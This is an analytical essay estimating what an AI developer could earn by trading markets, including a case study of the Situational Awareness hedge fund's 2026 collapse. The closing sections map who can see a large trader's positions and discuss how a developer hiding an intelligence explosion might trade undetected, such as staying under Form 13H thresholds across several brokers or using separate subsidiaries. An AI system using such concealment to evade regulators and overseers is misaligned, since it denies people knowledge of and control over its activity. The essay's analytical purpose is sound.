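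Most of the $543 billion did not come from edge. Hedge funds' capital grew by $643 billion during 2025, to $5.15 trillion, according to HFR's *Global Hedge Fund Industry Capital Surges Past Historic $5 Trillion Milestone* (2026), so they began the year with about $4.5 trillion. At 4%, roughly what US Treasury bills paid, that capital would have earned $180 billion without any skill. Rising share prices contributed more. The year was also exceptional, with an average return of about 12.6%, the best since 2009, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Turn Chaos Into Cash for Best Gains in 16 Years* (2026). Nearly a quarter of all the money hedge funds have ever made for investors came from that year.

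In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2014) separated skill from market returns. They took each fund's return before fees, subtracted what its investors could have earned in index funds, and multiplied the difference by the size of the fund. The result is the money the manager takes out of the market each year, whether it goes to investors or to the fund company.

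Peter Lynch's record at Fidelity's Magellan fund shows why a trader's margin over the market has to be multiplied by the assets he manages. In his first five years, he beat the market by 2% a month on about $40 million, and so took $800,000 a month from it. In his last five, he beat it by only 0.2% a month, but on assets that grew to over $10 billion, so he was taking more than $20 million a month.

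The average fund took about $3.2 million a year. But the median fund lost $20,000 a month against the index funds, according to CXO Advisory. The Investment Adviser Association's *Measuring Active Managers' Value Added* (2019) notes that the data cover more than 6,000 funds over three decades. Even if all 6,000 had existed at once, together they would have taken about $19 billion a year in 2000 dollars. Berk and van Binsbergen attribute about half of the average fund's take to spreading investors' money over more kinds of shares, which leaves less than $10 billion for choosing shares and timing the market. Nobody has published a similar total for hedge funds.

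### Why these sums cannot be added together

| Source of income | Yearly amount | Main weakness as a guide to an AI's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed races in shares | $5 billion | Rewards fast connections, not forecasts |
| Four well-known patterns | $0.2–13 billion | Depends on disputed trading costs |
| Skill of US mutual fund managers | Under $19 billion | Ends in 2011 |
| Revenue of the three largest market makers, 2025 | $64 billion | Before costs; includes private investments |
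| Gains of all hedge funds, 2025 | $543 billion | Mostly ordinary market returns |

The rows of the table add up to more than $600 billion, but they overlap. Market makers win many of the speed races, and many hedge funds trade on momentum. Profit from one source can also reduce profit from another. If an AI buys an underpriced share until the price is right, a hedge fund that would have bought the same share earns nothing from it.

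The records of single firms are a better guide. Medallion makes about $6.6 billion a year from forecasting, and Jane Street probably made around $17 billion from trading in 2025, after costs and excluding its private investments. An AI developer that matched both would earn about $24 billion a year, but it could get close to that only by becoming a market maker, with customers and brokers who know who it is. A developer that wanted to trade quietly would earn closer to $7 billion.

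### Could a better trader earn more than anyone does now?

Existing profits reflect only the opportunities that traders have already found, so they don't set a firm limit on what a trader could earn. The economist Fischer Black considered a market efficient if its prices were between half and twice the true value. If prices can be that far off, a trader who knew true values could find huge errors that nobody exploits today.

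Large pricing errors seem to exist only where they are corrected slowly. Bouchaud (2022), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, calculated that short-term errors in S&P 500 futures prices must be smaller than 0.05% and disappear within about ten minutes, because otherwise prices would jump back and forth more than they do. Fast traders compete to remove larger errors. They don't try to work out what companies are worth, so Bouchaud thinks prices return to true value only over several years.

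Suppose an AI finds $10 trillion of shares, spread over many companies, that are worth 50% more than their price, and that the market takes five years to correct this. The shares then earn an extra 8.4% a year. If the AI buys 1% of each company, it invests $100 billion and makes about $8.4 billion extra in the first year. If it buys 5%, it makes about $42 billion extra, less the cost of market impact, but it needs $500 billion, about a tenth of the hedge fund industry's capital. The AI could borrow some of the money, but prices might move further from true value before they recovered, and its lenders might demand repayment before then.

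An AI lead could end long before the five years are up. That would matter less here than in short-term trading, because rivals with equally good models would buy the same shares and raise their price, so the developer would profit sooner if it had bought first. There is no evidence yet that any AI can value companies this well. The language models in Wang's tests had no measurable edge in choosing shares.

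Bouchaud argues that people's orders cause most price movements, whether or not those people know anything, so traders profit mainly by predicting what others will do. If he is right, an AI that did this better than existing quantitative funds could also find profits that they miss. But these profits would be short-term, and the AI's own orders would quickly use them up.

### Betting on a whole market

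A trader who runs out of mispriced shares could bet on an entire stock market instead. A whole market is worth tens of trillions of dollars, which makes it large enough for any bet in most economic models. According to *Macro Finance in Inelastic Markets* (Koijen, 2022), these models predict that a government fund could buy 10% of the US stock market and raise prices by less than 1%.

*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimates that prices would rise by about 50%. Its inelastic markets hypothesis holds that every dollar moved from bonds into shares raises the total value of shares by about $5 (range $3 to $8). The reason is that many large investors follow fixed rules and don't sell just because shares have become expensive.

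Suppose a single fund owns the whole stock market. It has $80 in shares and $20 in bonds, and its rules require it to keep 80% of its money in shares. A saver sells $1 of bonds and puts the money into the fund, which tries to buy 80 cents of shares. Nobody else has any to sell, so the price rises until the fund's existing shares again make up 80% of its assets, which happens when the shares are worth $84 and the bonds $21. The fund's attempt to buy 80 cents of shares has raised the market's value by $4, five times the amount it tried to spend.

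Real markets have other investors, so Gabaix and Koijen also measured the effect. Large investors usually buy for reasons that also affect prices directly, such as good economic news, so Gabaix and Koijen looked for changes in these investors' holdings that such common causes could not explain, and measured how prices responded. Hartzmark and Solomon found some separate evidence that money alone moves the market. American shares tended to rise more on days when companies paid out large dividends, which investors then reinvested, according to Chicago Booth.

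The effect is smaller for single companies because investors readily swap one company's shares for another's. Work by Gabaix and Koijen and work by Bouchaud both suggest that buying 1% of a company raises its price by about 1% in the long run. The 6.5% in Novy-Marx and Velikov's formula is the same-day effect, most of which fades.

Suppose a stock market is worth $50 trillion, and an AI forecasts that it will be worth 10% more in a year. If the AI buys $100 billion of shares, or 0.2% of the market, it raises prices by 1% and pays about 0.5% extra on average. If it can later sell at the correct price, it makes $9.5 billion. If it instead keeps buying until prices reach that level, it spends $1 trillion, pays 5% extra on average and makes $50 billion, which is only about five times the profit for ten times the capital.

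The bet is also risky. A stock market can easily rise or fall by 15% in a year for reasons nobody can forecast, which would mean a gain or loss of $15 billion on a $100 billion position. The AI would then lose money about one time in four, even if its forecast of the average outcome was right. Medallion reduces this risk by making thousands of different trades, but there are only a few dozen large stock markets, and they tend to rise and fall together.

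A very large buyer also cannot get rich by pushing prices up and then selling at the higher price. In Bouchaud's theory of market impact, anyone who buys and then sells without a correct forecast loses money, because the sale pushes the price back down.

### The $1 trillion bet on interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish describe a much bigger prize in *AGI and the EMH*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis). They argue that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, interest rates would be much higher. People who expect to be rich next year have little reason to save today, and neither do people who expect to be dead. With less saving, borrowers have to pay more. The standard formula is

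r = ρ + σg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, and ρ measures how much people prefer having money now rather than later. The economy's growth rate is g, and σ measures how strongly people want to spread their spending evenly over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. At the end of 2022, the US government paid only 1.6% after inflation on 30-year loans.

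Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is far away or the market is wrong. They lean towards trusting the market, but they also estimate what a trader could gain if it is wrong. When interest rates rise by one percentage point, a bond's price falls by a percentage roughly equal to its **duration**, the average number of years until it pays out. Investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds with an average duration of four years. In Chow and colleagues' model, one well-known AI forecast implies that rates rise by three points, which would cut the value of these bonds by 12%, or about $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of that loss falls on bonds with more than ten years to run. Chow and colleagues count only that part as the trader's potential gain and round it down to $1 trillion.

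That is what all the owners of these bonds would lose together. To win all of it, a trader would have to short all of the bonds, which are worth about $2.2 trillion if their average duration is 17 years. Nobody could borrow and sell that many without driving the price down first.

An AI developer with $10 billion to risk would earn much less. Suppose it uses leverage of five to short $50 billion of bonds that each make a single payment in 20 years. If interest rates rise by three percentage points, the bonds lose 44% of their value and the developer makes $22 billion. The duration rule gives a 60% loss, but it is only accurate for small changes in rates. If rates first fall by one point, the bonds gain 22% and the developer loses $11 billion, which is more than it has.

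Such movements are common. During 2022, the 30-year rate rose by two points, and Chow and colleagues think inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks were more likely causes than AI. To survive a two-point fall in rates, the developer could sell short only about $20 billion of bonds. A three-point rise would then earn it a one-time profit of about $9 billion, or less than $2 billion a year if the rise took five years.

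A developer that knows powerful AI is close would expect a larger rise. In the model of Chow and colleagues, a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years raises the 30-year rate by 6.5 percentage points. The developer would make about $14 billion from that rise. However far rates rose, it could not make more than the $20 billion it sold the bonds for.

The bet also pays only once other investors expect transformative AI. A developer hiding an intelligence explosion would therefore have to reveal it, or wait for someone else to discover it, before collecting the money. Chow and colleagues add that if an AI killed everyone overnight, the bet would never pay because the market would never correct.

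### How quickly a trading fund reaches its limit

Short-term trading pays sooner, but it needs starting capital too. Suppose an AI developer could match Medallion's 66% a year before fees and reinvested all its profits until the fund reached a cap. The fund would reach the cap in ln(cap ÷ starting capital) ÷ ln(1.66) years. With $1 billion in starting capital and a $10 billion cap, that would take about four and a half years, and the fund would then earn $6.6 billion a year.

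| Starting capital | Years to reach a $10 billion cap | Years to reach a $30 billion cap | Years to reach a $100 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 9.1 | 11.3 | 13.6 |
| $1 billion | 4.5 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| $5 billion | 1.4 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| $10 billion | 0 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| **Yearly profit at the cap** | **$6.6 billion** | **$19.8 billion** | **$66 billion** |

Only the $10 billion cap has a precedent at this rate of return. A real fund's return would start to fall before it reached its cap, so these times are somewhat too short.

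If an AI lead lasts only a year, the starting capital matters more than a high cap. A fund that starts with $1 billion earns $660 million in its first year under any of these caps. One that starts with $10 billion earns $6.6 billion, even if it could grow to $100 billion. To earn $66 billion in the first year, a developer would have to start with $100 billion and find ten times as many profitable trades as Medallion.

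### What AI developers spend and raise

Large AI developers could easily provide $10 billion, but the profit would barely affect their budgets. Alphabet, which owns Google, expects capital spending of $195–205 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and the computers in them. A yearly trading profit of $6.6 billion would pay for about 12 days of that spending, and $24 billion would cover about six weeks.

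Selling shares brings in far more than trading. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever". A fund like Medallion would take more than 12 years to earn as much. At the first day's closing price, 1% of Anthropic was worth about $17.5 billion, so its owners could raise more by selling half a percent of the company than Medallion makes in a year.

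Trading profits do let the owners keep the whole company and avoid telling new shareholders what it is working on. This matters most to a developer that is hiding an intelligence explosion. But even at $24 billion a year, the developer would need five months to earn the $10 billion at the bottom of the main cost range in *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, and more than four years to earn the $100 billion at the top.

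The profits would matter most to a small developer that cannot raise billions from investors. A fund that started with $100 million and matched Medallion's return would earn more than ten times the cost of DeepSeek's final V3 training run in its first year. But it would need nine years to reach $10 billion, and its AI lead would probably last only months.

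## What happened to the fund that bet on knowing where AI was heading?

An AI developer could also bet on what it knows about AI itself, and one hedge fund has tried this on a large scale. Situational Awareness, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, reportedly gained 439% in the first half of 2026. In July it lost 67% and had to sell most of its shares to a rival to repay its lenders. The fund's edge was human judgement, with no sign that an AI trader produced any of its profits, but the case is still a test of whether someone who understands AI unusually well can turn that into wealth.

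### How the fund grew

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, an account he disputes, according to the AI news site The Decoder. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting very fast AI progress, and then started a fund with the same name. *As AI bubble warnings mount, a 23-year-old's $1.5 billion hedge fund* (Goldman, 2025) quotes an investor who said Aschenbrenner believed the only way to profit fully from human-level AI was to trade "in the most liquid markets in the world".

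The fund bought shares in companies that supply what AI developers run short of, such as electricity, data centres and memory chips. It also shorted some software companies, expecting AI to damage their business. The blogger kiankyars (2026) traced its early growth from regulatory filings. The June figure comes from Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*, and the last two figures come from later press reports.

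| Date | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | US-listed shares | $255 million |
| December 2025 | US-listed shares and options | $5.5 billion |
| March 2026 | Total assets, as reported to the SEC | $9.3 billion |
| June 2026 | Assets under management | Over $20 billion |
| Early July 2026 | Peak | $30–45 billion |
| End of July 2026 | What remained | About $10 billion |

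Sources disagree about how large the fund was at its peak. CNBC and the Wall Street Journal give $45 billion, while the New York Times gives more than $30 billion, with tens of billions more in loans (Dina, 2026, *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money*). The lower figure fits the other numbers better, because a 67% loss would leave $9.9 billion of $30 billion, close to what remained, but $14.9 billion of $45 billion. The higher figure may include some borrowed money.

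### What leverage of four does

Most reports put the fund's leverage at three to four times. If a fund has $10 billion of its own and buys $40 billion of shares, a 25% fall leaves it with just enough to repay its $30 billion of loans. The former hedge fund manager Martin Shkreli made this point about Situational Awareness, according to 华尔街见闻's *4倍杠杆有多危险？*. A fund with leverage of L loses all its own money when its holdings fall by 1/L.

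Lenders step in well before that. Suppose they require the fund's own money to make up at least 20% of its holdings. After a 10% fall, the shares are worth $36 billion and the fund's own money is down to $6 billion, or 17%. The lenders then make a **margin call**, a demand for more collateral. A fund with no spare cash has to sell $6 billion of shares to get back to 20%. Those sales push the price down further and can lead to another margin call.

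A fund that borrows more as prices rise makes itself more fragile. If the shares in the example first rise by 10%, the fund's own money grows to $14 billion, and it can borrow another $12 billion to bring its leverage back to four. A 25% fall then wipes it out, even though the shares are only 17.5% below their starting price. Without the extra borrowing, it would still have $3 billion. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, thinks the fund's lenders were "undoubtedly quite willing" to finance its growth this way.

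High leverage can lose money even when the forecast is right. If a fund keeps adjusting its borrowing to hold its leverage at L, its typical yearly growth rate, over and above the interest rate, is

g = Lm − L²s²/2

Here m is the yearly return that the shares earn on average above the interest rate, and s is their yearly volatility. Suppose both are 60%. Without borrowing, g is 42%. It peaks at 50% with leverage of about 1.7. With leverage of four it is −48%, so the fund loses about 38% of its money in a typical year, even though it was right to buy the shares. The average result is still a gain, but only because of a few enormous wins.

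Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, argues that a portfolio's compound growth rate is mathematically limited to half the square of its Sharpe ratio. A fund with a ratio of 1, which is good, can typically grow by at most 28% in six months. For 439% to be a typical result, the ratio would have to be about 2.6. So the fund's return in the first half of 2026 probably owed a lot to luck and very high risk, however skilled Aschenbrenner is.

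The fund cannot have applied leverage of four to shares across its whole portfolio. Its main holdings fell by between 27% and 54% in July, which at that leverage would have wiped it out. SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026) describes the figure as gross exposure, which adds together shares bought and shares sold short. The fund also owned assets it had not bought with borrowed money.

### The sale to Citadel

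AI shares fell in July because investors doubted that the huge spending on data centres would pay off. Chip companies had their worst month since 2002, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. Some of the software shares that the fund had sold short rose at the same time, so it lost money on both its long and short positions. On 24 July, the fund told its investors about the 439% gain and invited them to add money. Within days it was struggling to meet margin calls.

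The fund first tried to sell part of its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic had to approve any transfer of its shares, so the fund could approach only firms that already owned some. The Next Web's *Situational Awareness ran two auctions at once* reports that the fund offered a 20% discount and gave buyers 12 hours to decide. The $3.5 billion sale fell through.

Meanwhile, the fund was negotiating with Citadel, the hedge fund firm run by Ken Griffin. Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen reported for Reuters that Griffin had heard rumours that a firm was in trouble and told his senior staff to investigate. Before the market opened on 30 July, Citadel bought most of the fund's listed holdings at more than 10% below market price.

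CTech's *25-year-old AI investor's $16 billion bet hits a brutal reality check* and 华尔街见闻 value these holdings at about $16 billion, while SpotGamma values them at $20 billion. The two figures may cover different holdings, because SpotGamma describes the sale of everything listed that the fund held, but Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026), in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, report that Citadel bought only the part financed with borrowed money. If the holdings were worth $16 billion, a 10% discount cost the fund $1.6 billion.

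Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund was down 67% for the month but still up 80% for the year, according to Sen and Saini (2026). These numbers agree with the earlier ones. A gain of 439% turns $100 into $539, and a 67% loss then leaves $178, which is close to an 80% gain.

But only investors who had been in the fund since January earned that return. The fund had gained about 270% by the end of May, so someone who joined then would have lost about half their money by the end of July. Sosnick estimates that new investors put in as much as $20 billion while the fund grew from $3 billion to its peak. If they put in the full $20 billion, about $10 billion of $23 billion was left, and investors as a group lost more than half their money even though the fund was up 80%. The inflow may have been much smaller, because the filings show the main US fund had raised only $1.8 billion by March.

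### How the sale moved prices

The fund's former holdings rose sharply on news of the sale. By mid-afternoon on 30 July, the main ones were up 20% to 27%, according to SpotGamma, while an S&P 500 index fund was up 1.8%. Hut 8, a similar company whose shares the fund had already sold, gained 22.5%, but Nvidia gained only 1.9%. This suggests that fear of forced selling had pushed down the whole group of smaller AI suppliers. Part of the rise had other causes, since Bloom Energy, one of the fund's largest holdings, reported record earnings that morning and memory-chip companies also had encouraging news.

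Citadel gained from the recovery. If a share traded at $100 before the sale, Citadel paid less than $90 for it and could value it at $120 or more by the afternoon. Its main fund gained 5.94% in July, its best month since 2022, according to 金融界's *精准接盘AI抛售潮？* (2026). Griffin told clients on 21 August that Citadel had removed more than 80% of the portfolio's risk, using over 100 large private trades worth more than $4 billion. Those trades came to only about a quarter of $16 billion, but a buyer can cut risk faster than it sells by selling the most volatile shares first and hedging the rest. *Hedge fund of the year* (2026), an award article on Risk.net, says Citadel closed the positions at a profit.

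Jane Street, which had invested in Situational Awareness, lost about $15 billion in July. *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness* (Sen, 2026) attributes the whole loss to the firm's exposure to the fund. According to Doherty and colleagues, its stake in the fund and bad bets on Asian shares caused only part of the loss.

The second account is more plausible. To lose $15 billion on an investment that fell by 67%, Jane Street would have needed a stake of about $22 billion, which is half of a $45 billion fund and three-quarters of a $30 billion one. Jane Street also said its stake was flat for the year. "Exposure" in the first account may include AI shares that Jane Street owned directly and that fell along with the fund's. After the loss, Jane Street also cut its risk in other strategies, so the fund's troubles affected trades unrelated to AI.

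### What outsiders could see

*How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reported that the fund's followers studied its Form 13F, the quarterly list of its US-listed holdings, for investment ideas. The list was accurate but incomplete. At the end of 2025 it covered $5.5 billion, about 59% of the $9.3 billion in assets the fund reported to the SEC the following March. It left out loans, short sales, private companies such as Anthropic, and foreign shares such as those of the South Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix.

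Options made the list harder to interpret. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, and the form shows the value of the shares it covers, which can be many times what the option cost. The filing for March 2026 came to $13.7 billion, but $8.46 billion of that was bets against chipmakers, mostly through options that would pay if chip shares fell. The total didn't measure the fund's size or its optimism about AI, though Bankless' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's 'Situational Awareness' Files 13F Quarterly Investment Disclosure* described the fund as a "$13.7B tech mega fund".

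The fund's filings on Core Scientific, a data-centre company, were much more revealing. US investors have to report stakes above 5%, and in August 2025 the fund disclosed that it owned 5.8%. By October it owned 9.4%, and its updated report listed its individual trades over the previous 60 days. Anyone could read that it had bought 2.3 million shares at about $19.07 each that same day.

When the crisis came, the fund's newest Form 13F showed its holdings at the end of March. The filing for the end of June was not due until mid-August, and the large position the fund had built after March in the computing company Nebius was not yet public. Rival traders still worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Roytburg. Lenders were also offering parts of the portfolio to possible buyers that week, which gave other firms more recent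 information than the filings did.

The fund's profits had become public even sooner. In June 2026, about 19 months after the fund took its first money from investors, newspapers reported that it had gained more than 1,000% since launch. Outsiders had noticed the profits and traced them to their owner before anything went wrong, and Aschenbrenner's essay gave them a ready explanation. An AI developer trading only its own money would have no investors to talk to the press, but if it borrowed, it would be just as exposed to its lenders.

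### The SEC inquiry and the fund's return

In August the SEC sent subpoenas (legal demands for information) to Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America. According to Dina, the SEC wanted to know when the fund had traded and what it had told its lenders about its borrowing. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) note in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* that such an inquiry does not necessarily target the fund and can end without action.

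The fund replied that regulators could be expected to look closely at funds that "are high profile, produce significant returns, or have particularly dramatic drawdowns". The subpoenas followed the collapse rather than the 439% gain, so the case doesn't show that high returns alone would have prompted them. Hedgeweek's November reports on the fund mention no charges.

Within a week of the sale, the fund put $400 million into a private company, according to *Aschenbrenner makes quick return after near-collapse of Situational Awareness* (2026). It resumed trading listed shares in September. By the end of that month, it owned more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian computing company whose shares fell by 58% in October, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. The fund may have sold its shares before they fell.

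In July, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund no longer used leverage. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that by November he was discussing a return to borrowing. JPMorgan had withdrawn its loans, and the fund was looking for a chief risk officer. Its staff had grown from eight to about 30.

### Why the fund failed

The Decoder suggests that Aschenbrenner's view of AI could be correct and that his mistakes were timing and leverage. One bad month, July, cannot show whether a forecast about the next decade is right. But the recovery on 30 July reversed only part of the losses. A share that falls 40% and then rises 24% is still 26% below its starting price, and a 26% fall is enough to wipe out a fund with leverage of four. Shares in several of the same companies fell heavily again in October, when the fund was no longer being forced to sell. Iren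 lost 41% and Nebius 35%.

Other hedge funds were also betting on AI. Goldman Sachs (2026) found that AI accounted for almost 85% of stock-picking hedge funds' above-market gains in the first half of 2026. Over the previous year, those funds had moved heavily into memory-chip shares. When many funds own the same shares, one fund's forced sales can cause losses for the others, as happened to quantitative funds in August 2007. A developer with better forecasts than anyone else's would face the same risk if it bought what other funds already owned.

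Some of the fund's positions were too large to sell quietly. In March it owned 8.2% of Core Scientific and about 4–5% of several other small companies. If 5% of Core Scientific's shares changed hands on an ordinary day, a seller who limited itself to a tenth of that volume would need more than three weeks to sell a stake that size, but the fund had only days. Selling 1% of a company is estimated to lower its share price by about 1% in the long run, so by that estimate the sale would also have lowered Core Scientific's price by about 8%.

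But the fund's size does not explain the whole collapse. The fund reported owning only 0.8% of the memory-chip maker Sandisk in March, and Sandisk's shares roughly halved in July. Even if the fund's true exposure was several times larger, its sales could have caused only a small part of that fall.

Aschenbrenner partly blamed other traders. In his letter to investors, he described harmful trading in shares the public associated with the fund and compared the result to a bank run. In *A $45 Billion AI Fund Just Got Liquidated Like a Crypto Trader*, bitfinance also reports that hedge funds shared what they knew about the fund's holdings and shorted the largest ones.

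The data firm S3 Partners found no evidence of a widespread attack by short sellers, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness losses driven by crowded AI trades, not short-seller attack*. During 2026, short sales outstanding had risen 98% in Iren but fallen 10% in Sandisk. S3 also estimated that 30–40% of the short sales in CoreWeave and Core Scientific were hedges by investors who owned the companies' bonds. These figures make a coordinated attack unlikely, but they don't rule out that some traders profited from the fund's distress, because they exclude owners who sold their shares before the fund could.

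Leverage best explains why the fund was forced to sell after a bad month. The market's fall began the losses, and large positions and hostile traders probably deepened them, but none of these could have forced a fund without debt to sell. Without borrowing, the fund would have gained much less than 439%, but a 40% fall in the shares it held would have reduced their value by only 40%. About half of what it had left was its stake in Anthropic, which it could not sell in time.

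## Who can see a large trader's positions and profits?

A broker sees a large trader's orders as they arrive, while the public may wait more than a year for a partial list of its holdings. Clearing houses, exchanges, regulators, tax authorities and lenders see more than the public but less than the broker. Most see trades or positions, but only a few see profits.

### Brokers, clearing houses and exchanges

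Only members can trade directly on an exchange, so most traders send their orders through a broker. US brokers must find out who runs a company that opens an account, and which individuals own 25% or more of it. An AI developer with many shareholders may have no such owner, but a broker that lends billions of dollars to the developer's trading subsidiary will still want to know who controls the subsidiary.

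A prime broker revalues the trader's securities every day, so its staff can work out how much the trader is making. But they see only the positions held with their own firm, and large funds usually divide their business among several prime brokers. A trader who never borrows doesn't need a prime broker, but some bank still has to hold the shares.

After each trade, a **clearing house** steps in between buyer and seller and guarantees that both get what they are owed. For US shares, it deals with brokers, not their customers. Its daily report gives each member firm's number of trades and volume in each share, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Options records are more detailed, because brokers report the positions of each customer who holds at least 200 contracts (usually covering 20,000 shares) on the same side of the market.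 The SEC describes clearing reports as a starting point that helps investigators decide whom to ask for more information.

An exchange sees every order sent to its own market, along with the broker's identity. But a US stock trades on more than a dozen exchanges and on private venues, so no exchange has the full record of a purchase that a trader spreads among them.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

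In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a common database, the **Consolidated Audit Trail**, which they finished in 2024. It tracks each order in US-listed shares and options from when a customer places it until it trades or the customer cancels it. It recorded 154 trillion events in 2024.

If a trader buys shares on a Monday, brokers and exchanges must report the orders by 8 a.m. on Tuesday. Regulators get the raw data by 8 a.m. on Wednesday and a corrected version, with each order's history linked together, by the following Tuesday.

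In January 2026, after complaints about privacy and the risk of hacking, the SEC allowed the exchanges to remove the names and addresses of all customers, including companies, from the database. In March it also let them remove the numbers that identify large traders. Regulators still have a code for each customer that is the same at every broker, so an investigator can see that one unnamed customer bought the same stock through five brokers, but has to ask a broker who the customer is.

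Brokers normally answer standard electronic requests within ten business days, so an investigator who asks as soon as the corrected data arrive would have the customer's name about three weeks after the trade. But the standard request system doesn't use the audit trail's codes, so investigators must write to brokers separately to learn which customer a code belongs to. The industry was discussing replacing that system in 2026. The customer code comes from a tax number, so two subsidiaries of one developer would normally look like two unrelated customers.

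On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the database and pay for it with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Brokers and exchanges would continue to report substantially the same data, and the public can comment until 25 January 2027 (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*). The removal of names matters more than this change of ownership for a trader who wants to stay hidden.

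The audit trail leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and swaps, and the exchanges may delete its data after five years. It also records trades but not profits, so to calculate a customer's profit, an investigator has to find everything the customer bought and sold, including any offsetting bets in markets the audit trail doesn't cover.

### Reports that US traders and fund managers must file

| Report | Who files | Deadline | Who sees it | Status in December 2026 |
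|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 13H (large traders) | Anyone trading $20 million or 2 million shares in a day, or $200 million or 20 million shares in a month | About ten days after first reaching the threshold | SEC | In force; SEC has asked about thresholds five times as high |
| Form PF (private funds) | Registered advisers with at least $150 million in private funds | Quarterly for large hedge fund advisers, yearly for most others | Regulators | In force; new questions delayed to July 2027; higher thresholds proposed |
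| Form SHO (short positions) | Managers with large short positions | 14 days after each month | SEC; public sees only totals | Suspended until January 2028; under review |
| Form 13F (holdings) | Managers with at least $100 million of listed US securities | 45 days after each quarter | Public | In force |
| Schedule 13D or 13G (ownership) | Owners of more than 5% of a company's shares | Five business days for most buyers | Public | In force |

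Form 13H is the report most likely to reveal an AI developer's name to a regulator early. The thresholds apply to the combined trading of a parent company and everything it controls, and the trader must list its affiliates on the form. The SEC then issues a number that the trader must give to its brokers. A developer would need more than two years to buy $5 billion of shares without reaching $200 million in any month, or just over five months under the higher thresholds.

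A developer could break the law by not filing. Brokers have to watch for customers who should have filed, but each broker sees only the trades that pass through it, so a trader who uses several brokers could stay below the threshold at each. The audit trail could reveal the trader's total, but regulators can no longer use it to check whether a customer has a large-trader number.

Form PF is one of the few reports that show profits, because it covers a fund's monthly performance as well as its borrowing and exposures. Regulators keep the data confidential and use them for examinations and investigations, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Narrowing Hedge Fund Reporting Requirements* (2026). Under rules from 2023, a large hedge fund adviser must also report within 72 hours if a fund loses 20% of its value in ten business days, but a 20% gain doesn't require such a report.

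In April 2026, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, proposed to raise the filing threshold to $1 billion. The threshold for large hedge fund advisers, who must give more detail, would rise from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. The agencies estimate that the share of registered advisers who must file would fall from 70% to 40%, but the share of private fund assets covered would fall only from 96% to 94% (Mayer Brown, 2026). On 31 August, the agencies postponed a separate set of changes from 2024 so they could consider comments on the new proposal (Latham & Watkins, *SEC and CFTC Further Extend Compliance Date*, 2026).

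A developer that trades only its own money normally doesn't advise a private fund, so it would not have to file Form PF, whatever the filing threshold.

Short sellers are currently hard to identify in the United States. Under Form SHO, managers would report any short position that averages at least $10 million, or 2.5% of a company's shares, over a month. A federal appeals court sent the rule back to the SEC for more economic analysis, and the SEC postponed it to 2 January 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The first filings are due on 14 February 2028 (McDermott, *SEC extends short sale reporting and securities lending compliance*). The SEC's agenda included a proposal in October 2026 to make the reports less burdensome (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

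The SEC has postponed a related rule, on reporting share loans, to September 2028. Until then, the public gets the total number of shares sold short in each company twice a month, without the short sellers' names. In the European Union, a short seller must publish its name and position by the next trading day once the position reaches 0.5% of a company.

### Futures and European markets

US futures regulators learn who holds large positions much faster. Once a customer's position reaches a set size, such as 350 contracts (350,000 barrels) in crude oil, brokers report it to the CFTC every day and identify who owns and controls the account. The CFTC can then add up positions across accounts under common control. The public sees only weekly totals for each type of trader, published on Fridays for the preceding Tuesday.

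Futures markets also limit how much one trader can hold. A speculator may hold at most 1,200 corn contracts, or 6 million bushels, in the month of delivery. For futures on share indices and interest rates, the exchanges set their own limits, or set levels above which they can ask a trader to explain its position and order the trader not to increase it.

In the European Union, investment firms must report each trade in shares, bonds and many derivatives to their national regulator by the end of the next working day. The reports identify companies by an international code, so the regulator doesn't have to ask a broker for their names. If an algorithm at the reporting firm made the investment decision, the firm must also enter a code for that algorithm, but regulators could not use the code to tell an advanced AI from a simple trading rule. Britain, which has similar rules, began work on simplifying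 these reports in 2024, and the EU did the same in 2025.

### Tax authorities, lenders and shareholders

A company's tax return covers its profits from all markets together. A US company whose accounts follow the calendar year can file as late as the following October, so the tax authority may wait 21 months for details of a profit made in January. The company pays some tax during the year, but these payments don't show where its profits came from. Officials must keep the return confidential.

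A developer that spends more than it earns might owe no tax on its trading profits, but it would still have to report them.

Lenders and bondholders usually want to see a trading firm's accounts every quarter. Journalists got some of Jane Street's revenue figures from such documents. A trader can avoid this disclosure by using only its own money.

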